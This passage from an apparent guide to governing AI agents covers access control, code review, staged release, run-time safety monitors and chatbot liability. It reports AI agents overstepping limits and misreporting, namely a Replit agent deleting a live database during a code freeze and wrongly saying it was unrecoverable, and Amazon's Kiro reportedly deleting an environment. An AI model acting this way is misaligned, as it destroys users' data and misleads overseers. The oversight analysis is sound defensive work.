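R(a) is what account *a* may do directly, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the accounts and programs whose passwords, files or instructions *a* can change. An agent that can reset the administrator's password effectively has the administrator's rights, even if its settings don't list them. The shop has to trace these chains of access and cut any that let the agent change its own permissions, rules or logs. It has to repeat this check because any new script can create another chain.

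*Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Josh Epstein of Coder argued in December 2026 that governance has to sit in a layer agents can't touch. Coder sells environments for coding agents, so Epstein has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is sound and goes back to Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

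This separation will sometimes leave an agent stuck overnight because it needs access to one folder and nobody is available to approve it. A fixed rule can grant limited access automatically, such as an hour's read access to another product's stock records. A person should approve any access that lets the agent change something.

### Recovering an account

A password reset also grants access, since whoever receives the reset link can do everything the account can do. A customer might write that she has lost her phone, no longer uses her old email address and needs the link sent to a new one. Some people who write this are honest, but a model can't tell which ones from the wording.

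The identity check should therefore be a fixed rule. The shop's software might send a reset code only to a phone number or email address that has been on file for at least 30 days. The agent can start the process, but it can't see the code, choose where it goes or waive the check. Without the 30-day minimum, a fraudster could ask the agent to change the contact details on Monday and start a reset on Tuesday, and each request would look routine. The software should also send notice of any change to the old phone number or email address.

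If 500 fraudsters each ask for access to someone else's account, a model that judges such requests correctly 99% of the time will hand over about five accounts, and the fraudsters can improve their stories after each refusal. If the system instead requires a six-digit code and allows three guesses, each fraudster has a three-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and the chance that any of the 500 succeeds is about 0.15%.

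The code doesn't protect a customer if a fraudster has persuaded the phone company to transfer the customer's number. The shop could require a physical security key for staff accounts, since a thief could do more damage with them. Customers who have lost access to both their phone and their email will fail the check, so a person has to deal with them, using evidence that a thief couldn't find in a stolen inbox.

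Dayos, an automation company, has an agent that handles password resets without an engineer. This is safe only if a check of this kind takes place before each reset. Access requests from staff need the same treatment. A message saying "My manager has agreed" doesn't prove that the manager agreed, so the manager named in the personnel records should approve the request from their own login.

### One code change from edit to release

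The shop's 30-day refund rule counts from the dispatch date by mistake, and an agent gets the job of correcting it.

1. The agent creates a *branch*, a separate copy of the code that no customer uses, and edits the condition there.
2. It runs the tests, including one for a parcel that spent five days in the post.
3. It opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to add the change to the main version, and someone else reviews it.
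4. Software merges the approved change into the main version.
5. The shop releases that version to *production*, the systems its customers use.

| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and testing on a branch | The agent | Anyone can discard the branch |
| Adding a test | The agent | A reviewer sees it before the merge |
| Removing or loosening an existing test | An independent approver | The agent could make its own mistake pass |
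| Merging into the main version | A rule that requires passed tests and a reviewer other than the author | Other people will build on the change |
| Releasing to production | An independent approver, or a fixed rule for low-risk changes | Customers feel the effect |
| Changing the structure of a live database, or deleting from it | A person, after someone has tested the backup | Old code is easy to restore, but lost data may not be |

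The agent can work alone on a branch only if the branch is isolated from production. Running the tests means running the agent's code, so if the test server holds the password to the live database, a mistake on the branch can delete real orders before a reviewer has seen the code. Tests should use invented data and no production credentials.

According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, the classifier now receives the state of the code before it judges a command that resets a branch, because such a command can discard unsaved work. It also receives information about whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted, because code that is routinely sent to the team's private repository would be leaked if it were sent to a public one.

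Databases need more care than code because restoring the old program doesn't restore the old data. Suppose a release deletes the "dispatch date" column and then fails. The previous version of the program still looks for that column, so it fails too. Engineers avoid this by splitting the change across three releases. The first adds a replacement column and fills both, the second reads from the new one, and the third deletes the old one some weeks later. Only the deletion is irreversible, so a reviewer should spend the most time on that step.

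In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. The agent also wrongly told the user that the data couldn't be restored. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

### When the author is an agent

*Branch protection* is a set of fixed rules in the service that stores the code. Typically, nobody can edit the main version directly. A change has to go through a pull request, pass the tests and get approval from someone other than its author. This applies separation of duties to software, and a company can set it up in an afternoon.

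How well this protection works depends on its settings. An approval should lapse if the author adds code afterwards, just as consent to a £600 refund lapses if the amount changes. Administrators can often bypass the rules unless another setting prevents it, which is another reason to keep agents off administrators' accounts. Changes to the files that define the tests and the release process need a named owner's approval, because an agent that can rewrite those files can pass any check.

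Agents make it harder to say who the author is. Priya might tell an agent what to fix, then approve the pull request it opens from its own account. The software records two parties, but Priya chose the task and may have steered the work, so nobody independent has reviewed it. For important code, the company should count the person who gave the instructions as an author and require a colleague's approval. When agents share engineers' logins, an agent on one engineer's account can approve the work of an agent on another's, and the log will wrongly show that one engineer reviewed the other's work.

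TechTarget reports that in a January 2026 survey of 1,100 developers, only 48% always checked AI-generated code before committing it, although 96% didn't trust it to be functionally correct. The survey was by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Developers commit code before they merge it, so a reviewer may still see what the author skipped. Branch protection can require someone to approve the code before it is merged, but it can't ensure that they read it.

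### The Cost Explorer interruption

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), customers in one mainland China region reportedly lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud, for about 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Amazon and the *Financial Times* gave different explanations for the outage.

The newspaper's sources, four Amazon employees by The Stack's count, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. They said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outcome foreseeable.

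Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon described the event as extremely limited and denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

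The accounts are compatible on the point that matters most for prevention, which is that the role used allowed too much. A narrower role would have blocked the action whether an engineer, a script or an agent attempted it. Kiro's default request for authorisation is a weaker safeguard because a user can turn it off or approve a request without reading it.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but the agent still mattered. If the newspaper's sources are correct, it chose a drastic repair that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. Staff can hold excessive permissions for years without using them, but an agent that tries whatever its account allows is more likely to use them and do damage.

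Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access for agents. If it does, the review seems to come at the right point, because checking an agent's role once, before the work starts, is much easier for a colleague than judging every command the agent then runs.

### Four outages in a week

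*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. The worst, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for six hours. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. Only the earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents.

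The most widely repeated claim was that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported this from the newspaper's account, before Amazon had responded. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, also told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop, according to Roytburg's account of documents that CNBC obtained. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day programme for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, such as ordering and payments. The reported longer-term plans included deterministic safeguards and "agentic" ones, in which AI agents do the checking.

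On 11 March, Amazon published its second correction in three weeks, as Quinn (2026) points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. In it, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

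The report of senior sign-off is therefore disputed and should not be cited as Amazon's settled practice. However, the denial covers only approvals for people who use AI tools. It would be consistent with a programme that slows down changes to 335 important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them, and with the peer review that Amazon had announced in February.

The requirement is also better tied to the system being changed than to the use of AI. If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off on AI-written code would have missed the wiki incident, because a person carried out the bad advice. A requirement for "AI-assisted" changes also relies on engineers to declare that they used AI, whereas software can detect that a change affects the checkout. Once most code is AI-assisted, such a requirement no longer distinguishes between changes. By 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code,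 according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

Amazon also attributed the wiki incident to systems that let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have, though this cause has received less attention. A second person's approval might have stopped the error, but a barrier between systems would have contained it even if two people had approved it.

### How much code people can review

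Coding agents shift approval from single commands to finished changes. Anthropic reports that agents at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro work unattended and that engineers receive finished pull requests, in Nuro's case the next morning. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

Suppose a company has eight senior engineers who review every change made by its 40 junior and mid-level engineers. If each of the 40 makes two changes a day and each review takes half an hour, the 80 reviews take 40 hours, or five hours a day for each senior engineer. With 25% more changes, each would spend six and a quarter hours a day on reviews, which leaves little time for anything else. If they reviewed only the tenth of those changes that touch payments, live data or access rights, each would spend about 38 minutes a day.

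*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer argues human approval becomes unreliable when people have to give it repeatedly. "Humans are not terribly consistent," the engineer said. Reading a whole change with its tests may hold a reviewer's attention better than clicking through prompts, but probably not for six hours a day.

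People are still closely involved at the most advanced companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a Google DeepMind figure that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The figure measures how much help the agents needed, not how many faults people found. The other 12% may still have been reviewed before release.

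Evidence on the damage from AI-written code is poor. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by such code. But a company that releases thousands of AI-written changes a year will probably have at least one outage from them, even if they're safer than human-written ones. The useful number would be outages per thousand changes, counted separately for AI and human authors.

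### Senior sign-off or staged release

A *staged release* gives a new version to a small share of customers first, then to more in steps if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, software or staff *roll back* to the previous version. Suppose a shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and a faulty release breaks every checkout that uses it. If all customers get the release and the repair takes six hours, the shop loses 6,000 orders. If only 1% get it and software rolls it back after an hour, the shop loses about ten.

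Smaller faults are harder to detect. If 2% of checkouts normally fail and the new version raises this to 4%, the shop would need about 500 orders for a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten orders an hour, that takes about two days. The shop can either wait or expose more customers to the fault.

Some invented figures illustrate how the two safeguards compare. Out of 1,000 changes, six faulty ones get past the automated tests. A senior engineer spends half an hour reviewing each change they are given and catches half the faults in those changes. Staged release exposes 80% of faults when they have reached only 1% of customers, and the other 20% reach everyone. The riskiest tenth of the changes contains half the faults.

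| Safeguard added after the tests | Expected harm, in faults that reach every customer | Senior engineers' time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0 hours |
| Sign-off on every change | 3.0 | 500 hours |
| Staged release | 1.2 | 0 hours |
| Staged release, and sign-off on the riskiest tenth | 0.9 | 50 hours |
| Staged release, and sign-off on every change | 0.6 | 500 hours |

On these figures, staged release is more effective than universal sign-off and takes none of the senior engineers' time once it's running. Extending sign-off from the riskiest tenth of changes to all of them takes another 450 hours and prevents the equivalent of about 0.3 full outages, or roughly 1,400 hours per outage avoided. That would be far too much for a small business, but it might be worthwhile for a company that can lose six hours of sales across a whole country, provided the reviewers still catch half the faults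 in their five-hundredth hour of review.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of staged release because it assumes that faults appear early. In July 2026, Microsoft shipped a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, its office software. The fix contained a bug that locked up the servers under a certain kind of load. It ran worldwide for more than three months before an outage in November, according to Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*. Microsoft said that AI agents weren't involved. A week of staged release would have caught the bug only if that load had occurred during the week. Tests that imitate unusual loads or a careful reviewer might also have caught it.

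Sign-off is also the better safeguard when customers wouldn't notice the harm or when it can't be undone. A change that leaves the login page open to attackers doesn't reduce orders, so monitoring shows no problem at any stage of the release. A staged deletion still permanently destroys the records of the first 1% of customers. Changes to access rights, payments and live data should therefore go to a senior reviewer, even in a company with excellent monitoring. A new product page layout can be released in stages once it passes its tests.

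Automatic safeguards also need limits. In October 2025, a timing fault in AWS's automated management of internet addresses erased the regional address of its database service, DynamoDB, and the disruption spread through AWS. Hall (2026) stresses in *AI code quality* that the cause was ordinary automation, not AI-written code. A rule that blocks programs from removing an address while a live service depends on it would apply to both old scripts and new AI agents.

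Rollback needs testing as well, because it can increase losses, as it did at Knight Capital. A company that plans to rely on it should practise on a quiet day, with a harmless change, and record how long it takes. If rollback takes two hours, a checkout fault will lose the company at least two hours of orders from the affected customers, however quickly someone spots it.

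## Physical safety

A shop can't undo a collision the way it can roll back a faulty checkout release. Suppose its warehouse uses driverless carts, each steered by a neural network that sends ten commands a second to the motors. No supervisor can approve each command, and some machines are much faster. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that balances a pendulum upright by sending a new command every four milliseconds. At that rate, if a person needs one second to notice a problem and press a button, the network sends 250 commands in the meantime.

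The check on each command therefore has to be automated too. People can set its limits before the cart moves and decide whether the cart may restart after a stop.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple controller, which engineers can verify, stands by. A monitor switches control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the range of states from which that controller can still recover. Crenshaw (2008) explains that this design combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

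Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. The fast one is too complicated to verify, while the slow one has been proved correct. The fast program may reorder the items but can't add, delete or change any. A checker then reads the result once, and if the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is always right, whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

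This works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. With a moving machine, there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct, so Sha's monitor checks the state the command would leave the machine in. It allows the command if the simple controller could still recover from that state, and rejects it otherwise.

Nesti and colleagues show how a monitor can calculate this. The pendulum's state, *x*, consists of two angles and the speeds at which they are changing. The researchers estimated which states their simple controller could recover from, and described them with one inequality:

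**xᵀPx < 1**

*P* is a table of numbers calculated from a model of the pendulum. The left side is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, and it approaches one as recovery becomes doubtful. The monitor calculates this value every two milliseconds and switches to the simple controller when the value reaches one. The network regains control only when the value has fallen below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough that the network began to lose control of it, the simple controller stabilized it.

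Strictly speaking, the monitor should test the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the boundary before the next check. Nesti and colleagues omitted this test because their boundary was conservative and they never saw such a jump. Omitting it in a vehicle that carries people would need a better justification.

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the design allows for. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight software was new, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle. This restricts the newer, better controller even in situations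 it could have handled safely alone.

### When a cart has to start braking

For a cart, the simple controller can be a program that only brakes. The monitor then has to know how much room a stop takes. A cart moving at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during the reaction time *t*. If it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2. The total distance is

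**d = vt + v²/2a.**

Suppose the automatic monitor takes 0.3 seconds to start slowing the cart, including the wait for the next laser scan, the calculation and the brakes' delay. A remote operator watching a video feed takes 1.5 seconds. The cart slows by 2 m/s every second on a dry floor and by 1 m/s on a wet one.

| Speed and floor | Braking distance | Total with the monitor | Total with an operator |
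|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, dry | 2.25 m | 3.15 m | 6.75 m |
| 3 m/s, wet | 4.5 m | 5.4 m | 9 m |
| 6 m/s, dry | 9 m | 10.8 m | 18 m |

On a dry floor at 3 m/s, the monitor must begin stopping the cart when the clear distance ahead falls to 3.15 metres. If it uses that figure on a wet floor, the cart will still be moving at about 2.1 m/s when it hits the obstacle, because the figure assumes a dry floor. The shop should therefore use the wet-floor figure everywhere, unless it can reliably detect a wet floor.

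The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a worker walks towards the cart at 1.5 m/s during the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop, the monitor needs another 2.7 metres.

If someone steps out from behind a shelf two metres ahead of a cart moving at 3 m/s, no controller can stop the cart in time, so it needs a speed limit. With the automatic monitor, a cart can stop within two metres on a dry floor at speeds up to about 2.3 m/s. If stopping depended on the operator, the limit would be 1.1 m/s, which is slower than most people walk.

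Nesti and colleagues built a similar system on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, it enters zones that limit its speed to 1.5 m/s and then 1 m/s. In the last zone it stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop began within 100 milliseconds. They also imitated an attacker by doubling the network's speed commands. The zones slowed the rover near the walls, and it still finished its course.

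The monitor ran in a separate part of the computer with no internet access. It used only laser distance measurements, while the network also used a camera. The researchers had to set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They also made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would have, because larger ones would have repeatedly stopped the rover in the two-metre-wide corridor. Warehouse operators will also be tempted to shrink the zones, but they should first slow the carts in narrow aisles.

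### Shutdown systems in factories

Chemical plants separated control from safety long before they used neural networks. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. A control system keeps the liquid in a tank at the right level. A separate *safety instrumented system* shuts the inlet valve only if the level gets dangerously high. Designers have to keep the two systems separate enough that a failure in the control system can't disable the safety system.

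IEC 61508 also grades safety functions by how rarely they fail when needed. For functions that act only occasionally, the lowest of the four grades allows failure in up to one demand in ten, and the third-lowest allows it in fewer than one in 1,000.

Suppose the control system lets the tank overfill once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both systems read the same level sensor, and that sensor causes a tenth of the control failures. The shutdown system can't catch those, so the yearly chance of an overflow becomes

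0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011,

or about once in 92 years. Sharing one sensor has made an overflow 11 times as likely.

A separate safety system also has to work when it is needed. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck during filling. The tank had an independent high-level switch, but staff had left it in a position where it couldn't operate, and petrol overflowed and exploded. The safeguard depends as much on regular tests of the whole chain, from sensor to valve, as on separation.

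A plant can let a model adjust the control system to save energy, as long as the model cannot change the shutdown system's limits, sensors or software. A poor adjustment may then stop production, which is expensive but not dangerous.

### What CISA says about language models

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, power stations and traffic signals. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions in industry and can invent plausible but false information.

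"Safety" here means physical safety, so the sentence doesn't rule out using a language model to draft maintenance plans. The guidance is voluntary, and models have improved since it appeared. But even a more reliable model can't be verified the way a shutdown circuit with one threshold can, and the model may be too slow.

CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A plant can account for both points by using human approval for decisions that can wait. For example, an engineer can safely take ten minutes to review a model's proposal to raise a boiler's target temperature by five degrees. If the pressure then jumps, a fixed limit has to act at once, because the engineer may not notice in time. The guidance supports this division by recommending thresholds at which the plant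 stops using the AI and returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision *run-time assurance*. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to keep a complex function within safe bounds, even if the function can't be certified in the usual way. Some fighter jets already have a system that levels the wings and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. This helps when the pilot has passed out from high g-forces.

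Switching abruptly to a backup can be disruptive, so some newer designs blend the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The software keeps simulating that turn from the aircraft's current position, and records the smallest margin, *h*, that would remain to any limit. It then sends the controls

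**(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).**

When the margin is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to one and the backup takes over. The constant β sets how late and how sharply this happens.

The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system completed all 14 test points. The measured g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the software's model does. A wider margin would fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The system supervised a human pilot, so the tests are evidence about the safety layer but not about how an AI pilot would behave under it.

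In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones with a learned controller that kept them apart by changing their speeds. In the simulation, an attacker corrupted the drones' satellite positions to make dangerous encounters look safe. The researchers calculated the worst traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data and tested two filters that used it. One filter overrode any speed command that broke a hand-written safety condition in that situation, but this made almost no difference. The other gave the worst case to the learned controller as its input and let it choose the response, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

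Zongo and Wei conclude that a controller with learned safety behaviour performs better when it keeps its authority. That seems too broad as advice for other machines. Their override predicted one second ahead and defaulted to the least bad speed when none met its condition. Simplex requires a backup that can certainly complete its manoeuvre, which this override lacked. The better filter offers no guarantee either, since it relies on the learned controller to react sensibly. A drone could combine cautious inputs for the controller with a verified escape manoeuvre as backup.

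Overrides can also interfere with a controller that keeps learning in flight. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a filter that changes a drone's commands only when they would take it past its pitch and roll limits. If the learning part gets no information about these changes, it treats them as errors and corrects more strongly, which can make the aircraft less stable. The design avoids this by accounting for each intervention in the learning process.

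Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the general principle as separating capability from authority. A powerful model may propose actions, but it can carry them out only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safety hold. They also warn that the monitor's logic can be correct while its information about the world is wrong. For example, a correct braking rule won't stop a car for a pedestrian that the perception software has missed.

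### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air got too steep. MCAS involved no AI, and it followed its fixed logic on both flights. But it used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it.

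A test of the logic alone would have passed, because the specified response to a reading that steep was to push the nose down. The error was trusting the reading. A safety function, like an independent approver, needs a second source for any input that could make it dangerous.

The pilots were supposed to be the backup if MCAS malfunctioned. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but a congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it.

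Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it, and for a warehouse cart, which can stop. A function that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that software can use the middle value. If the readings are 5, 6 and 70 degrees, the software uses 6. This method still fails if ice blocks all three sensors at once, so designers sometimes add a different kind of instrument.

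### Human control of weapons

Decisions to use force also differ in how much time they allow. A president may have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but that is enough time for a person to refuse. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections, and covers only the decision itself. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 went further and promised human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision. That matters because a president who sees only a machine's warning of an attack has no independent basis for doubting it.

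A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. People can control it by deciding beforehand where, when and against what kind of target it may fire. Software can enforce the limits on place and time, but it can't reduce the difference between a combatant and a civilian to a simple condition. There may also be no safe fallback, because holding fire protects bystanders but can leave the crew exposed.

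Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, they decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on them (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the instrument's legal status is undecided. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The 128 countries involved will continue talks until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Any one of them can still block the result, since the decision requires consensus.

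## Public statements and messages to outsiders

Nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. Messages are also harder for software to check than payments. Software can compare a payment's amount with a limit and its account number with a list, but the harm in a message usually lies in the text rather than the recipient. Software can check "Your parcel left on Tuesday" against the courier's record, but it has no record to check for "This kettle is quiet enough for a nursery". A message may also bind the shop. If an agent tells a customer that she has until January to return a kettle, the shop may have to accept the return in January.

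A policy engine can still check a message's recipients and channel, which is often enough to distinguish four kinds of message.

| Kind | Example at the shop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from approved text | The returns policy | A person approves the text once, and software shows it word for word |
| Free conversation with a customer | Help with choosing a kettle | The model writes, but facts and promises come from records; staff check a random sample later |
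| Statement in the shop's name | A press release, an advertisement or a social media post | A named person approves the exact text before it goes out |
| Emergency warning | A notice that a kettle can catch fire | Two people confirm a prepared text, and a correction is ready to send |

Approving every chat reply isn't practical, since 3,000 one-minute checks a day would take 50 hours. Having the model choose from approved passages avoids most of this work. It may still pick the wrong passage, but a customer who asks about gift cards and gets the returns policy will usually notice.

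### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

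In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A notice that the chatbot may make mistakes is therefore a doubtful defence, though the tribunal didn't have to consider such a notice.

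The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so a company that does produce its terms might do better. The decision also doesn't show how often language models produce false statements, because the airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked, and the wrong sentence may have been fixed text written by an employee. If so, every passenger who asked the same question could have received the same wrong answer. Approved text therefore needs someone responsible for keeping it correct, and the chatbot and the web page should take the rule from the same record so that they always match.

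### Fixed facts with generated wording

The safest way to let a model talk to customers is to take prices, entitlements and promises from a database or approved text, and have the model write only the words around them.

Suppose Leila bought a kettle for £40 plus £3.95 delivery, and it arrived on 10 November. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 30 days after delivery and refunds the price but not the delivery charge. On 5 December she writes that she no longer wants the kettle but is away until the 14th, and asks whether she can return it then.

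| Part of the reply | The model writes everything | Software supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "No problem at all, enjoy your trip!" | "Thanks for telling us before the deadline." |
| Deadline | "Just send it back when you're home," | "You can return this order until 10 December 2026." |
| Refund | "and we'll give you all your money back." | "We will refund £40.00. This doesn't include the £3.95 delivery charge." |
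| Close | "Safe travels!" | "Would you like a returns label today?" |

The first reply is friendlier, but it gives away four extra days and £3.95 that nobody at the shop agreed to. For the second reply, the model wrote the opening and closing and chose a template for unwanted goods. Software added 30 days to the courier's delivery date and copied the price from the order.

To enforce this, the shop can have the model return a draft with markers where the deadline and the refund belong. Software fills in the markers and rejects any draft that has a digit or a currency sign anywhere else. The check will miss promises made in words, such as "take all the time you need". A second model can look for those, but it will miss some too. For subjects where a wrong promise is expensive, such as warranty claims, the shop can replace the model's wording with approved text.

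The AI still has to guess which template applies. Customers have different rights if the kettle is faulty, so the wrong template would accurately state a rule that doesn't apply to Leila. The shop can avoid the guess by asking her to select "faulty" or "unwanted" from a menu.

People need help with figures too. The Moffatt decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each. Based on its itemised figures, Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 and should have paid C$969.48, so the tribunal should have awarded C$670.88 in damages, C$20 more than it did.

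### Approval before publication at US brokers

US brokers already have to sort their messages by audience. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, defines a "retail communication" in its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* as a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered supervisor, called a qualified principal, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. Firms can supervise messages to smaller groups more flexibly. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt from prior approval, as are messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

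A mailing program can apply the 25-person threshold by counting recipients, but the threshold suits a chatbot badly because a bot could give much the same advice to 1,000 investors in separate conversations. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) acknowledges that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume. It proposes to let each firm decide which categories of message need approval before use. Firms would weigh eight factors, such as how complex the product is, who prepared the message and whether earlier messages had caused concern. A firm that didn't review everything beforehand would have to train its staff and monitor what they sent. It would remain responsible for every message, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

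The notice also contains some evidence on how well approval works. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use, and 10% broke its standards. A principal has to approve a message before the firm files it, so about 17,000 faulty messages apparently got past a qualified reviewer. These figures don't show what share of faulty messages principals catch, because nobody counted the faulty drafts they stopped.

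Firms filed 4,501 messages before using them, and 24% broke the standards. Most of those came from firms in their first year, whose messages broke the standards 69% of the time. The rate for other firms was about 6%. An organisation could likewise start by reviewing everything from a new agent or product line, then relax the requirement as results come in.

The drawback of FINRA's proposal is that the firm that profits from an advertisement would decide whether anyone checks it before it runs. Firms generally have ten business days after an advertisement first runs to file it with FINRA, and FINRA's staff took another 15 on average to review filings in 2025, so a misleading advertisement could run for five weeks before FINRA objected. FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, but it asked commenters for data. In October 2026, FINRA was still reviewing the comments and expected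 to file the change with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. Until the rule changes, a principal must approve retail communications before they are used.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

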